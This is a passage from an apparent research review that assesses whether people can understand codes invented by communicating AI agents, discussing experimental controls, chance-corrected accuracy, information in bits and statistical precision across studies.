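| New kinds of pictures | People above chance | People above chance | People fall towards chance |
| Noise in place of pictures | Agents at chance | Agents at chance | Agents may succeed |

Researchers can check whether people use the messages by pairing each one with a different, randomly chosen game, which breaks its link with the target. If people still beat chance, they must be relying on something other than the message, such as an unusually typical target. None of the guessing experiments seems to have included this control. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* shuffled symbols to calculate a baseline for purity, but did not show people shuffled words. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* came closer by shuffling the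 positions of one-hot tokens on the screen, but this tested whether the layout helped people, not whether the tokens did.

**Distractors from the target's category.** Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) used this control in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, with agents that sent lists of numbers instead of symbols. Pairs of agents with the same vision network picked the target from 64 random pictures about 99% of the time. When choosing among 32 pictures of the same class, such as 32 magpies, they were right 47% of the time, compared with 3% expected by chance. Their messages therefore carried more information than the picture's class.

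Among the human tests of invented codes, only the basic game in *Learning to Draw* partly used this control, because some distractors happened to belong to the target's class. The map test in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* had no same-category distractors. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues showed people ten similar-looking pictures, but with captions in English rather than an invented code.

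Mahaut and colleagues trained their agents on photographs of objects, then also tested them on scenes and faces. Pairs with the same vision network were right 100% of the time on scenes and 98% on faces. Pairs with different networks were right 95% of the time on scenes and 48% on faces. Chance was below 2%.

One component of the messages shows why changing the pictures is useful. With the original photographs, it picked out black dogs on white backgrounds. With scenes, it picked out dark objects, including killer whales and people in black clothes, against snow, tablecloths or pale floors. A person who had learned it as "black dog" would have done well with the first set and badly with the second.

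The 2017 crowd test only partly used this control. Its pictures came from a different collection than its labels, but the agents had already practised the game on that collection. In the map test, the unlabelled classes were new to the participants but not to the agents.

Testing on noise images is a check to run on the agents before recruiting anyone, because people can't be expected to find a dog in noise. The agents that Mahaut and colleagues trained scored at chance on this test. The human studies do not appear to have reported it for the codes they used. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents succeeded on noise, but they had learned only from the game. The sender that also learned English labels was not tested, so it is unknown whether labelling would have removed that success.

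Naming games need a different control, because the partners don't choose among pictures. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi, 2026), two agents built shared captions using the Metropolis-Hastings rule. In the control, the listener accepted captions at random, at the rule's average acceptance rate. The rule led to better transfer of visual information, so the acceptance rate alone can't explain its benefit. The experiment that paired people with a naming agent included agents that accepted or rejected everything, but none that accepted at random at a matched rate.

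Ochiai and colleagues also found that agents with very different vision networks developed fewer and coarser shared captions. Mahaut and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between how similar two agents' vision networks were and how well the agents communicated. Their agents trained on a shared reward, which may have helped them overcome the differences.

Partners can agree on a name while still grouping things differently. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) proposes measuring this directly in agents by calculating the distance between their category centres for the same word before and after they interact. With people, researchers could have both partners sort the same pictures before and after a game and check whether their groupings become more alike. Okumura and colleagues recorded people's categories before and after, but compared them with the hidden true groups instead of the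 agent's categories.

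## Putting the studies' scores on one scale

People's scores in the guessing tests range from 8% to 86%, but comparing these percentages directly is misleading because the number of candidates varied. Two measures can put such scores on one scale, but they capture different things and rank the studies differently.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

The chance-corrected score is

(a − c) / (1 − c),

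where a is the share of answers that people got right and c is the chance level, which is usually 1 divided by the number of candidates. The top line is the gain over guessing, and the bottom line is the largest possible gain. Guessing gives 0 on average, and someone who is always right scores 1. For three of the main results, the scores are:

- English words attached to symbols, in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*: 68% of two gives (0.68 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.36.
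- An unlabelled dot on a map, in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*: 70% of two gives (0.70 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.40.
- Sketches trained to look like the photograph, in *Learning to Draw*: 38.3% of ten gives (0.383 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.31.

If people either know the answer or guess blindly, this score is the share of trials in which they know it, and it doesn't depend on the number of candidates. People who got 38.3% of the sketches right with ten photographs to choose from would then get about 66% right with two.

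People may instead judge, with some error, how well each photograph fits the sketch, and pick the one that seems to fit best. With nine distractors rather than one, they have many more chances to go wrong. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for every photograph, 38.3% with ten candidates corresponds to about 79% with two, well above the 68% and 70% in the other tests. Showing people the same sketches with two candidates and with ten would show which conversion is more accurate.

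### Measuring information

The other measure is how much information a person's choice carries about the target, in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely candidates. If wrong answers are evenly spread over the distractors, the information is

I = log₂ K + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(K − 1)),

where K is the number of candidates and a is again the accuracy. The first term is the uncertainty about the target before the person chooses, which is 1 bit with two candidates and 3.32 bits with ten. The other terms are negative and subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The chosen candidate is the target with probability a, and each of the K − 1 others is the target with probability (1 − a)/(K − 1).

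The three results become:

- Words: 1 − 0.378 − 0.526 = about 0.10 bits.
- Map: 1 − 0.360 − 0.521 = about 0.12 bits.
- Sketches: 3.322 − 0.530 − 2.386 = about 0.41 bits.

The sketches have the lowest chance-corrected score but carry more than three times as much information as the map, because a correct choice among ten candidates rules out nine instead of the one ruled out in a choice between two. A two-picture test can't show more than 1 bit, however much the message contains. The three results are almost the same as a share of the maximum, at 10%, 12% and 12%.

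The chance-corrected score is therefore better for judging how often people understood a message, and the information measure is better for judging how far the message narrowed down the candidates.

The formula gives the least information compatible with a given accuracy when all candidates are equally likely to be the target. Uneven errors raise the information above this minimum. In 17.3% of the sketch games, people chose a wrong photograph of the right class. If the ten photographs had formed five pairs, each pair sharing a class, the information would be 0.50 bits instead of 0.41.

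Averaging over items can also understate how much information participants got. If participants in the word test understood 36% of the pairs perfectly and guessed on the rest, the average would be 0.36 bits, not 0.10.

### The guessing tests side by side

The table adds the invented symbols and captions that Lazaridou and colleagues tested in 2020, the made-up words from *Shaping Shared Languages*, the flag descriptions from Carmeli and colleagues, and the tangram game that Jones and colleagues ran with GPT-5.

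| What people saw | Anchor | Candidates | Participants | Practice | Agent score | Human score | Chance-corrected human score | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols (2020) | None | 2 | Not stated | No | 98% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Words attached to symbols (2017) | English labels | 2 | Not stated | No | 100% | 68% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Unlabelled dot (2021) | Labelled map | 2 | 198 | No | – | 70% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
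| Captions chosen by predicted success (2020) | English | 2 | Not stated | No | 83% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Made-up words, with Llama 3 (2025) | Word list learned beforehand | 4 | 15 | Yes | – | 66.2% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Sketches, game loss only (2021) | None | 10 | 6 | No | 100% | 8.3% | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Sketches, both losses (2021) | Visual likeness | 10 | 6 | No | 93.3% | 38.3% | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| The same sketches, with feedback | Visual likeness | 10 | 6 | 30 games | 93.3% | 37.8% | 0.31 | 0.39 |
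| Invented one-word flag names (2026) | Some English word parts | 10 | 15 | No | 71% | 43% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| English flag descriptions (2026) | English | 10 | 15 | No | 97% | 85% | 0.83 | 2.24 |
| Tangram descriptions, with GPT-5 (2026) | English | 10 | 109, including human pairs | 50 rounds | 99% | about 70% | 0.67 | 1.49 |

(A dash marks a missing figure. The scores for made-up words and tangrams are for pairs that took turns as sender and receiver. The agents' 100% in the 2017 test reflects the researchers' choice to use only games that the agents had won.)

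Neither measure corrects for how hard the distractors were. The machine-written captions that Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues tested on nearly identical video frames have a chance-corrected score of only 0.03. The 20-line sketches were tested on ordinary photographs, which are easier to tell apart, so the captions' low score doesn't mean that English is harder to read than a sketch.

Carmeli and colleagues also allowed up to five words for the English flag descriptions but only one for the invented names, so some of the gap between 0.83 and 0.37 may be due to this difference in length. In their tests between machines, cutting ordinary English descriptions of flags from five words to one lowered GPT-4o's score from 94% to 78%.

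Even the chance level can be hard to define. In the tangram game, a player could get 29% by elimination. Using 29% for c instead of 10% lowers the chance-corrected score from 0.67 to 0.58.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues scored GuessWhich by the number of guesses, which requires a different conversion. The equivalent of the chance-corrected score is (r − g)/(r − 1), where g is the average number of guesses and r is the number that random clicking would need. People needed about seven guesses, roughly 25% fewer than random clicking, which gives a score of about 0.28. That is slightly below the sketches' score, although people could ask nine questions in English. The distractors were deliberately similar to the target, which probably explains much of the low score.

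The step counts in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* can't go on the same scale, because nobody measured how many steps people needed without tokens.

### Many answers about few items

The precision of a score depends on more than the number of answers. Suppose that researchers test several codes and that every participant sees every item, such as a sketch or a pair of pictures. The variance of the average score is then roughly

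V = σ²ₚ/P + σ²ₘ/M + σ²ᵣ/R + σ²ₑ/N,

where P is the number of participants, M the number of items, R the number of training runs and N the number of answers. The first three σ² terms measure how much scores vary between participants, items and runs, and σ²ₑ is the variation left over in single answers. Recruiting more people reduces the first and last parts of V but does nothing about the other two.

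The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) that language researchers often tested whether a result would hold for new people but not whether it would hold for new words. The usual remedy is to treat items, such as words, as a random effect, meaning a sample from a larger set of possible items.

In the sketch test, six people judged the same 30 sketches. If their answers had been independent, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 9 points, but it was only 2.5. They probably recognised mostly the same sketches, although the estimate is rough with so few people, and the standard deviation was 7.4 points in the group with feedback. Close agreement between participants can produce a very small p-value, but it doesn't show how well people would recognise other sketches by the same agent.

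New sketches are very easy to produce, so the researchers could have shown each person different ones. With 180 different sketches, the margin of error would have been about 7 points, compared with up to 17 for the 30 they used.

For the word test, a standard formula gives the number of independent answers that the ratings are worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of ratings, m is the number per item and ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item. If people understood 36% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, ρ would be about 0.26. With ten ratings per pair, the 2,980 ratings would be worth about 880 independent ones.

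GuessWhich had even fewer items, because all 56 players saw the same ten secret pictures. The two versions of the answering agent performed about equally on nine of them, and the earlier version did slightly better on the other. We can't tell from these ten pictures whether the versions would differ on a wider range of scenes.

*Shaping Shared Languages* used a random effect for the round but not for the pair of players, although each pair contributed four rounds. Its main statistical result, the effect of regular structure on success, probably still holds because the estimate was more than 11 times its standard error. Even if a pair's four rounds contained no more information than one, the standard error would only roughly double, and the effect would still be clear.

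### One training run is one code

Differences between training runs can be larger than the sampling error within each run. In the map test, the five models' scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, while chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.6 points with 300 independent answers per model. The clearest map gave people 0.26 bits of information, and the worst gave them none.

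Most of this variation came from the one model that failed to train properly. One failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to over 70%, so even five runs give little information about how often a new code would be unreadable.

The word test used one training run, and the sketch test used one for each setting. If codes in the word test varied as much as the maps did, another run could easily have scored 56% or 80%. Training on English labels may make codes more consistent, but the researchers did not test a second such code on people.

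Allowing for the small number of items in the word and sketch tests, and of runs in the map test, gives these approximate 95% ranges for the chance-corrected scores:

- Words: 0.25 to 0.47.
- Map: 0.10 to 0.69.
- Sketches: 0.12 to 0.51.

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the three scores could easily be due to chance. The sketches' lead in information is also uncertain, because the lower end of their range corresponds to only about 0.08 bits. The ranges for words and sketches would be wider if they included differences between training runs.

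### Comparing agents' signals with human ones

People don't always understand each other's signals either, especially when they can use only one word or a few straight lines. If h is people's accuracy with signals that other people made for the same task, then

(a − c) / (h − c)

is the share of the achievable gain that people get from the agent's signals.

In the data from Lazaridou and colleagues, how the agent compares with people depends on which human captions are used. With the best human captions, people scored 97%, so the agent's 86% is 77% of the achievable gain. With captions picked at random, people scored 81%, and the agent's share rises to 116%. When an automatic rule picked the human caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions, people scored 87%, almost the same as the agent. The best captions are the better standard because this agent could see the distractor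 as well as the target. Random captions would be a fair comparison for an agent that saw only the target.

Two of the studies with language models also included human pairs. Mixed pairs achieved about 75% of the human pairs' gain with made-up words and about 72% with tangrams. In these studies, h measures how well two people develop signals together, not how well a newcomer reads signals others have made.

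The word, map and sketch tests had no such comparison. For the word test, researchers could ask people to choose one of the same 100 labels for each target, then show those labels to new participants. For the sketch test, people could draw the photographs with 20 straight lines, and for the map test, they could arrange the ten classes on a page. If participants scored 75% with labels chosen by other people, the 68% scored with the agent's labels would represent 72% of the achievable gain. If they scored 95% with the human-chosen labels, the same 68% would represent 40% of the achievable gain.
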